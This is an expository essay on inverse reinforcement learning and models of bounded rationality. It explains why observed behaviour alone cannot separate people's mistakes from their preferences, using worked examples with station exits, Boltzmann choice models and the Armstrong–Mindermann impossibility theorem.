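# Modelling bounded rationality so that AI systems can tell people's mistakes from their preferences

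## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from a record of what somebody did, such as the roads a driver took. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much the driver values it. Software can then use the function to plan routes for the driver in places where nobody has observed the driver's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name Google Maps as the largest published application of IRL they know of. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used the inferred preferences to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

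Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how their preferences lead to their actions. A driver may take a longer route because they missed a turning, didn't know about a shortcut, or kept to a familiar road. An algorithm that assumes drivers always choose the best route for what they want will conclude that the driver who missed the turning prefers the longer route. Bounded rationality is decision making limited by the available information, time and computation. Researchers who model it try to build those limits into the inference, so that the algorithm treats the longer route as a preference only when the driver preferred it.

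### Reward, policy and planner

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, so the description of the situation must include anything from the past that still matters. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate this with golf. The situation is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. Harder shots land less predictably, and each stroke has a reward of −1.

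The worth of an action includes what it leads to. Write $R(s,a)$ for the immediate reward of action $a$ in situation $s$. The full value is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where the sum averages over the situations $s'$ that might follow, supposing the best choices from then on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are.

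A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A perfect golfer's policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ every time. Real golfers have other policies, even if they want exactly the same thing. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy:

$$\text{policy} = \text{planner}(\text{reward})$$

The planner covers everything that turns a golfer's desire for a low score into a swing, including how many strokes ahead she thinks, what she remembers about the green, whether she has misjudged the wind, and how steady her hands are. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the IRL problem in the same form, as inferring a reward function from a policy computed from it. The observer sees only the policy, so has to supply a planner to infer the reward.

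In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the simplest model of how people choose, a planner that never errs. Even then, they found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since every action is then as good as every other, and doubling all the rewards changes no choice. They broke the tie by picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the rule is a convention, because nothing in the person's behaviour favours a wide margin over a narrow one.

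Economists study the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust explain that both fields assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and both find that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Another problem is that a perfect maximiser should nearly always do the same thing in the same situation, and people don't. Economists explain this by assuming that the person can see something the observer can't. On this account, a commuter who took the bus on Tuesday had a reason that is missing from the data. In its standard form, this approach doesn't allow for the possibility that the commuter made a mistake.

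### Running the planner backwards

Inverse planning is the Bayesian version of the idea. Instead of one best-fitting answer it gives a probability for every candidate. Baker and colleagues write Bayes' rule for a person's goal as

$$P(\text{Goal} \mid \text{Actions}, \text{Environment}) \propto P(\text{Actions} \mid \text{Goal}, \text{Environment}) \; P(\text{Goal} \mid \text{Environment})$$

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before the person acted. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that somebody with that goal would have acted this way, which the planner computes. Multiplying the two for each goal and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions. The posterior can also be used to forecast the person's next action, by averaging the predictions under each goal,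 weighted by how probable the goal is.

In their model, an agent moves through a maze and incurs a small penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so short paths are best. The agent usually takes the best step, and a rationality parameter β sets how reliably it does so (the Boltzmann model). To see whether people reason this way, they showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving around a wall among three lettered goals, and paused them at various points to ask which goal it was heading for. The volunteers took into account the routes the dot could have taken but didn't. When it went around a wall that had a gap, they judged the goal straight through the gap less likely, but when the wall was solid, they didn't count the same path as evidence against that goal.

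The comparison between versions of the model is the part most relevant to telling mistakes from preferences. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They built a version of the model for each explanation. If the agent has a single fixed goal, a detour can only be noise, and the best fit needs a low β. If the agent can change goals or make a stop along the way, the same detour makes sense as a plan for a different purpose. The version with changing goals matched the volunteers' judgments best, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.82 for the fixed goal. When another 16 volunteers judged earlier moments after seeing the whole path, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.57.

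These correlations are high, but a crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards scored 0.96 and 0.91. In the first experiment, a few trials produced most of the difference between the rule and the model. The correlations also measure only agreement with observers' guesses. The dots had no real goals, so the experiment is evidence of how people interpret behaviour, not of whether they interpret it correctly. The model also assumed that agents knew the whole maze, which ruled out false beliefs.

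Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, apply the Bayesian treatment to whole reward functions. They put a prior on rewards and, for each reward, a probability distribution over the policies a person with that reward might follow. This distribution represents the planner, including the observer's uncertainty about it. Their algorithm accurately recovered the preferences of demonstrators who acted sub-optimally, and it produced policies that served those preferences better than the demonstrators had. These results assume a planner in which people choose better actions more often, with only the strength of that tendency unknown. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the framework accepts any other form of planner, but it does not determine which one describes people.

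### Thinking has a price

Economists traditionally held that people pick the action with the highest expected utility. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, and that it is often rational to take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of somebody who has seven gambles to choose from and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it and never looks at the other five. If the fifth gamble were a certain $12, an observer who assumed the person was a perfect planner would have to conclude that they preferred the second gamble to $12, even though they never saw the $12 option.

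Starting in the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented systematic errors of judgment and attributed them to heuristics, fast rules of thumb that sometimes fail. Researchers have since proposed so many heuristics that, according to Lieder and Griffiths, it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. This is a serious problem for inferring preferences from behaviour, because the inference requires a model that predicts what a person with given preferences would do.

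A more exact notion came from artificial intelligence. Researchers there asked which program is the best that a given machine can run, with the time it spends running counted against it. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, carry the idea across to brains and minds: the aim is the decision with the highest expected utility once the costs of computation are taken into account. Lieder and Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. In simplified notation, the best heuristic $h$ for a decision is the one that maximises

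$$E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of running } h]$$

The burden of using a heuristic depends on how long it runs, how much of the mind it ties up, and what else the person could have done with that time and attention. If looking at five more gambles would raise the expected payoff by $1, but the person would give up $2 to avoid the effort, then stopping at the second is right. On Lieder and Griffiths's account, people use a rule of thumb that evolution, development and learning have mostly worked out beforehand, so they don't have to solve this equation in their heads.

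*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect limits of this kind in any finite mind. In its model, a person knows how a signal arises, sees the signal, and has to choose the best action given what they saw. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no procedure can always do this in a manageable time unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even when only two signals are possible. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that ordinary choices are hard, but it does make it odd to assume by default that people plan perfectly.

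Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how close people come to making the best use of their limited cognitive resources, and offer their analysis as a method for generating models. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that the method sometimes turns into the claim that people really are resource-rational, and argues that the two should stay completely separate. The objection matters for inferring preferences. If an algorithm assumes that people think exactly as much as is worthwhile, it will attribute a person's bad habit of stopping too soon to thinking being very effortful for them, and so will never detect the mistake.

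### Kinds of mistake

A person makes a mistake when they choose an action that is worth less than another available action, judged by their own reward function and the true facts. When outcomes depend on chance, an action's worth is its expected value, so a good bet that loses is not a mistake.

People can make mistakes in planning, belief or execution. A planning error is a failure to work out what the available information implies, as when a chess player doesn't look far enough ahead. A belief error starts from wrong information. An execution error is a slip between intention and action, such as pressing the wrong button. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends inverse planning to cover similar mistakes, including plans that fail because planning is limited and actions that are carried out wrongly.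 It also covers mistaken goals, where the person confuses what they want with something of similar meaning. Different mistakes need different help, since telling someone the facts corrects a false belief but doesn't prevent a slip in execution.

An action can be sensible given what a person believes and still be a mistake given the facts. Someone who believes a door is locked acts sensibly by walking round the building, but if the door was open and they wanted the short way, the walk was a mistake. Similarly, the person with the seven gambles followed a good rule by stopping at the second, but the $12 was available. Even after subtracting $2 for the trouble of looking, it was more than the second gamble could pay.

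### Two exits

Suppose a person leaves a station by exit A, and exit B is hard to find. One hypothesis is that they prefer A, and another is that they prefer B but search too little. If the choice of A has probability 0.9 under both hypotheses, then by Bayes' rule observing it multiplies both priors by the same number. The odds between the hypotheses therefore don't change, even after a thousand such observations.

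Suppose that on another day there are clear signs to B, and the person takes B. If someone who prefers A would do that with probability 0.1, and someone who prefers B with probability 0.9, then equal priors become odds of 9 to 1 that the person prefers B and had been searching too little before. The signs helped because they made the two hypotheses predict different choices.

But a third hypothesis is that the person prefers B and dislikes searching. Such a person will also take A when B is hard to find and B when the signs are clear.

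| Hypothesis | Takes A, B hard to find | Takes B, B easy to find | Product | Posterior from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Prefers B, searches too little | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 47% |
| Prefers B, dislikes searching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 47% |

The two remaining hypotheses disagree about whether the person made a mistake. Suppose A is worth 5 to them and B is worth 8 before accounting for the effort of searching. If that effort reduces B's value by 1, B is worth 7, and taking A was a mistake that left them 2 worse off. If it reduces B's value by 4, B is worth only 4, and A was the right choice. An assistant that urges them to keep looking would help in the first case and harm them in the second, though a better sign would help in both. Watching more choices in these same two situations will never change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. More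 generally, even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine which reward function and planner produced it.

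## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

In the station example, two explanations fit one person's choices equally well, however long the observer watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general and much worse than this. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, every possible reward function fits everything the person does.

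In their setting, the observer knows the situations, the actions and what each action leads to. The observer also knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict every action. To keep the mathematics simple, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy picks a single action in each situation.

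### Any reward function fits any policy

A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ together explain the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for the chosen $R$. The converse half of the theorem fixes the planner instead. By definition, any policy that a given planner can produce comes from at least one reward function.

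A planner that ignores what the person wants describes nobody, so the proof can look like a trick. But an observer who rejects the planner for that reason is relying on an opinion about people, and that opinion did not come from the policy. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and nobody can compute it without $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

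### Explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "degenerate" for three explanations that can be built from the policy alone. In one, the reward is always zero, and an indifferent planner $p_\pi$ produces the policy $\pi$ regardless of the reward. Under this explanation, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

In another, a greedy planner $p_g$ picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action the person takes in each situation and 0 to the others, so the planner picks exactly what the person does. In this account, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever they do.

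The remaining explanation reverses both parts. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Paired with $-R_\pi$, it gives

$$-p_g(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$$

because the minus signs cancel. This person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Suppose the person at the station always takes exit A when B is hard to find, and always takes B when the signs are clear. The table compares the degenerate explanations with a sensible one, in which the person prefers B but gives up looking for it, and with the negation of the sensible one. The last column is for an assistant that acts on the reward function in that row and can lead the person to either exit equally easily.

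| Explanation | Reward for A, B when B is hard to find | Reward for A, B when signs are clear | Where the assistant leads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Either exit, both times |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever they do | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | A, then B |
| Anti-greedy planner, that reward negated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | B, then A |
| Prefers B, searches too little | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | B both times |
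| Prefers A, takes the worse exit when signs are clear | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | A both times |

All five rows predict the person's behaviour perfectly, yet between them they recommend every possible combination of exits.

The potential loss is large. The regret of an assistant's policy $\mu$ is the difference between the best value anyone could achieve under the true reward function and the value that $\mu$ achieves:

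$$\text{Reg}(\mu, R) = \max_{\mu'} V_R(\mu') - V_R(\mu)$$

Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The policy's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst achievable values under $R$, because the policy's own value cancels. For the $R$ with the widest gap, that gap is the worst regret possible, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. At the station, the worst regret is 2, from leading someone to an exit worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no assistant can guarantee less.

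Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown corruption, and saw little novelty in applying the bound to this case. The reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the more important contribution.

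### Why simple explanations don't help

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann make this preference exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A prior based on this measure gives lower probability to hypotheses with longer programs, typically halving the probability with each extra bit. Similar impossibility results in machine learning generally disappear under such a prior.

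This one doesn't. Take the simplest planner and reward function that together explain the policy. A program that outputs them needs only one more step, applying the planner to the reward function, to output the policy. From the policy, a few more instructions produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner the instruction is "ignore the reward and do this". For the greedy one it is "score 1 for doing this, then pick the highest score". So if $K$ is complexity and $(p, R)$ is the simplest pair that fits, then

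$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for some small constant $c$, and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs.

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters, so that the simplest explanation would be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, one in which these conversions never add more than $c$ to the length, for a $c$ that seems intuitively low. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem. For ordinary languages the requirement looks mild, since picking the highest score takes only a loop and a comparison.

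In a reasonable language, any pair $(p, R)$ also has nearly the same complexity as its negation $(-p, -R)$. If the minus signs add five bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit still favours the shorter version by 32 to 1. But which version is shorter may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether the programmer records rewards or penalties. Observing behaviour can't change the odds, because both versions fit it perfectly.

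Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

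The argument so far shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest available. For simplicity to favour them over the sensible explanation, the sensible explanation must also be well above the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that the sensible explanation contains information that the policy lacks. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner has to include the exact size of this effect for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to classify the effect as a bias, but a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a preference. Such an account would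 let us calculate how much reward each mistake loses in every situation. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate explanations, because the indifferent and greedy planners lose nothing and the anti-greedy planner loses the same amount at each step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

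The conjecture could still be false. The policy comes from a complicated brain and is presumably very long, so the sensible explanation could also be very long and still be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate explanations, which contain the policy, would then contain the sensible explanation and be slightly longer. Similarly, physicists expect the real laws to be the shortest program for producing a list of every event in history, though the list itself would also fit all the data. People have long failed to find a simple route from behaviour to preferences, but this is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

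There is less reason for such optimism about people. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes people as attributing preferences to find out what to satisfy, not to predict behaviour better. If so, the shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour need not contain a part that corresponds to what they want. The NIPS reviewer asked for more rigorous support for the equivalent assumption in the submitted draft, then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. The result about negated pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

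### When the observer knows the planner

An older and milder ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how the person decides. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when behaviour rules out some candidates but leaves more than one. This is the case with Ng and Russell's perfect planner, where many reward functions fit the same policy. If the person at the station always takes the best exit, then choosing B under clear signs excludes every reward function that ranks A higher there, whereas the same choice excludes none if the planner is unknown.

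Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh to compare a planner known to be optimal with a person whose rationality is unknown. For the optimal planner, some of the ambiguity about rewards is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Observing the planner under all possible rules for how actions lead to new situations would resolve the rest. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve any ambiguity, because an indifferent planner can produce any behaviour there too.

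Another NIPS reviewer objected that existing methods perform well without recovering the true reward function. That is a fair defence when the purpose is imitation, and Skalse and Abate agree that the inferred preferences can then differ from the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help a machine copy the behaviour. But the inferred preferences must be accurate if the purpose is to find out what somebody wants.

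Dynamic discrete choice gives a more exact idea of how much an observer has to assume. Rawat and Rust trace the results to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, among others. The reasons that only the person can see enter the standard model as shocks, which are random bonuses or penalties for each action. With shocks of the usual distribution and a scale of 1,

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

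Suppose a commuter takes the bus nine times for every time they walk. In a logit model, which adds a random shock to the value of each option, these choices imply that the bus is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than walking if the shocks have a scale of 1. If the shocks are twice as large, the same choices imply a difference of 4.4. The observer therefore has to assume a distribution for the shocks before inferring how much more the commuter values the bus.

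Even then, behaviour determines only differences in value. In the station example, a policy consists of two free probabilities, one for each situation, but there are four rewards to find. Economists can reduce the four unknowns to two by treating the reward of one action in each situation as known, for instance by setting it to zero. They also have to fix the discount factor γ and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. They commonly assume that these beliefs match the facts, which excludes belief errors from the start.

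Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of a known reward can matter a great deal. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, the reward function

$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

produces the same behaviour as $R$. Suppose exit B leads to a bus stop and the person values the bus ride at 5. Ignoring discounting, setting $h$ to 5 at the stop and 0 elsewhere moves the 5 from the ride to the act of taking exit B. Both versions correctly predict that the person takes B. If the bus company then moves the stop to exit A, the original reward function predicts that the person will switch to A, and the altered one predicts that they will keep using B. Some predictions about new circumstances are safe from this problem, and observing the person in two sufficiently different environments can recover the rewards up to a constant, but only if the rest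 of the model is right.

### Normative assumptions

Paul Christiano makes a related argument without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He grants the observer unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. To outperform human experts, a system must identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

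Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as rational, or as a plausible preference, that observation cannot supply. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, will settle the rest. At the station, one might assume that people take the exit they prefer when both are easy to find. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy explanations, and the one in which the person prefers A. To rule out the greedy explanation too, one might assume that an exit's value doesn't depend on how hard it is to find. But for somebody who dislikes searching, it does, so this assumption would decide the question at issue by counting their choice of A as a mistake without any evidence that it was one.

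People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors, beyond simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. An AI system could in principle adopt the same priors. But people don't always agree. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices violate expected utility theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Copying human judgments of rationality would therefore require choosing whose judgments to copy and when to collect them.

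Information about how a person reaches a decision might help separate their mistakes from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and for this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If she called because she worked out her chances from the cards and thought she would win, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence made her think he would win, she wants him to win. To use this difference in reasoning, an observer still has to assume that a given step in Alice's brain is an estimate of her chances.

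Resource-rational analysis restricts planners more systematically, by admitting only those that make the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it could in theory explain many biases as optimal for our ancestors' environments, and so provide a prior over planners. They doubt that anyone can do this in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false. The second objection is weaker against versions such as Lieder and Griffiths's, in which a person's own learning also shapes their heuristics. But restricting planners isn't enough without an assumption about which preferences are plausible. Someone whose reward is to do whatever they do gets the highest possible reward without planning ahead, so the greedy explanation still counts as an ideal use of limited computation.

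Christiano accepts that inference from behaviour can succeed in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. He had in mind models in which errors are either noise in the observer's measurements or random choices biased towards better actions.

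## Treating errors as random noise

The standard model of random choices biased towards better actions is Boltzmann rationality. It gives each action in a situation the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q$ is the full value of an action and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they come closer to picking the best action every time.

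Suppose two routes are worth 2 and 1 to a driver, and β is 1. The driver then picks the better route with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or 0.73. This is the same as $1/(1+e^{-\beta \times \text{gap}})$, where the gap is the difference in reward, so a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 also gives 0.73. A driver who cares half as much but has twice the β therefore chooses with the same probabilities, because they depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. This is harmless for one person with a constant β, but it is a problem when β may differ between people, or between the same person's decisions when rested and when tired.

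Noise can also help the observer. How often a noisy chooser takes each route gives information about how much better one is than the other, while a perfect maximiser's choices show only which is better. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann choices can be arbitrarily more informative about rewards than perfect ones, provided the observer has the right model.

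### Where the formula comes from

At least four lines of work lead to this formula, and they differ on what the randomness is. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive desirability $v$, and that people choose it with probability $v$ divided by the sum of the desirabilities of all options. The relative odds of two options therefore don't depend on what else is available. Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model when desirability is an exponential function of reward, as *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains. The exponential keeps desirability positive even when rewards are negative.

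Economists start from the shocks that only the person can see. They usually assume that each option's shock comes independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such shocks with scale σ is below any number $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/\sigma})$. A person takes the better option unless the other one's shock is larger by more than the gap in value, so setting $d$ to that gap gives the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. Daniel McFadden used this model for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and say it is popular because it saves computation. Normally distributed shocks, for instance, give no such simple formula.

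Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, arrives at the formula without any theory of how people choose. Suppose a group of drivers averages 10 km of motorway and 2 km of side streets per trip. Many probability distributions over routes have those averages. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, because that one assumes the least beyond the data. It gives each route a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot f}$, where $f$ lists the route's features (here the two distances) and θ holds one weight per feature. These weights serve as the reward function. Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths they had not used for fitting. Their first version also counted randomness in the environment as entropy, which made it favour risky actions where outcomes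 were uncertain. They corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness of the choices.

The remaining derivation makes information costly. In the theory of rational inattention, people decide how much to find out about their options, and pay more the further they reduce their uncertainty. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best strategy produces choice probabilities of the same exponential form. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2013 account charges people for departing from a default policy $p_0$. The person chooses probabilities $p$ to maximise

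$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

and the solution is $p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$. If the default treats all options equally, this is the Boltzmann model, and 1/β is the price of information.

The default affects choices when it favours one option over another. Suppose the driver with routes worth 2 and 1 has a habit that gives the worse route a default probability of 0.9. With β = 1, they take the better route only 23 per cent of the time. An observer who left the habit out of the model would conclude that the worse route was worth 1.2 more than the better one.

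### Preference or mistake

Economists treat the shock as part of what the person wants, while most machine learning researchers treat it as an error. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007), for example, uses the Boltzmann formula to model people who fail to optimise. Both interpretations use the same formula, so a good fit to someone's choices is no evidence for either.

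The difference is large for an assistant. Suppose the options are again worth 2 and 1, with β = 1, and the assistant can either leave the choice to the person or always pick the option worth 2.

| What the randomness is | Average value if the person chooses | Average value if the assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences the observer can't see | 2.31 | 2 |
| Errors | 1.73 | 2 |
| Costly information, with an equal default | 1.62 | 2 |

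If the shocks are preferences, the person gains from choosing, because they take the second option only on days when it is better for them. Their average utility is $\log(e^2+e)$, or 2.31, when the shocks average zero. If the shocks are errors, they get 2 on 73 per cent of days and 1 on the rest. If information takes effort to acquire, they make the same choices, but the effort lowers their average by another 0.11. The person behaves identically in all three cases, but the assistant should leave them alone in the first and take over in the other two.

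The two traditions can differ slightly over a sequence of choices. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir compute $Q$ as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on, whereas the economic version includes the value of future shocks. This difference does little to help an observer tell errors from preferences, because a modeller can combine either way of computing $Q$ with either interpretation of the noise.

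### Estimating the costs of deciding

A single β combines every limit on a person into one number. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates some of these limits. Its planner has parameters besides the reward function, such as the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the environment. An inverse planner searches for the parameters that best reproduce the person's observed behaviour. Researchers fix some parameters as a standard of good decision making and estimate the others.

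Their main example splits deciding into two steps. The person first turns observations into beliefs, possibly with a bias, and then turns beliefs into actions. Both steps have a price, so the person maximises

$$E[\text{total reward}] - \lambda_1 I_{\text{decision}} - \lambda_2 I_{\text{specification}} - \lambda_3 I_{\text{recognition}}$$

The $I$ terms measure, in units of information, how far the person's choice of actions, model of the environment, and belief updating each depart from a default. The estimated $\lambda$s describe the decision maker. A high $\lambda_1$, for instance, means that the person's actions stay close to their default even when circumstances call for something else. Ortega and Braun's formula includes only the $I$ term for actions.

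Jarrett and colleagues intend their method for fields such as medicine, where a doctor might order the same scan for almost every patient. If researchers fix the benefit of the scan from medical evidence, the doctor's behaviour implies that the doctor finds it hard to depart from routine. If they instead assume that departing from routine is easy and estimate the benefit, the same behaviour implies that the doctor values scans highly. Researchers using the method must state which of the two they are assuming, but they have to make that choice themselves. The choice is the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires.

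Most work on IRL still doesn't attempt this separation. Rawat and Rust surveyed the field in August 2026 and found relatively little research on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people, or on whether people settle for less than the best option because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

### Options that resemble each other

Luce's rule has a well-known flaw. If two equally good routes each have a probability of one half, adding a copy of one cuts the other's probability to a third. Real routes have many near-copies, since a driver can change lanes at any point and a robot arm can move along slightly different curves. The model's predictions therefore depend on how many variants of each route the modeller lists.

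Bobu and colleagues repair this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} \text{sim}(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here ξ is a trajectory (a whole path or movement), and similarity decreases as the distance between two trajectories' features grows. Two identical routes each get half weight, so the route without a copy keeps its probability of one half. The model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

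To test it, they recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and showed the rest a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between equally long routes to the left and right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same routes plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The sample is small, and neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes, but the result is much closer to what LESS predicted.

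This error also distorts the preferences inferred from people's choices. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model fits the first group's choices if the left route is worth 0.1 less than the right, but it fits the second group's only if the left route is worth 0.7 more than each route on the right. It would look as if adding routes on the right had made people prefer the left.

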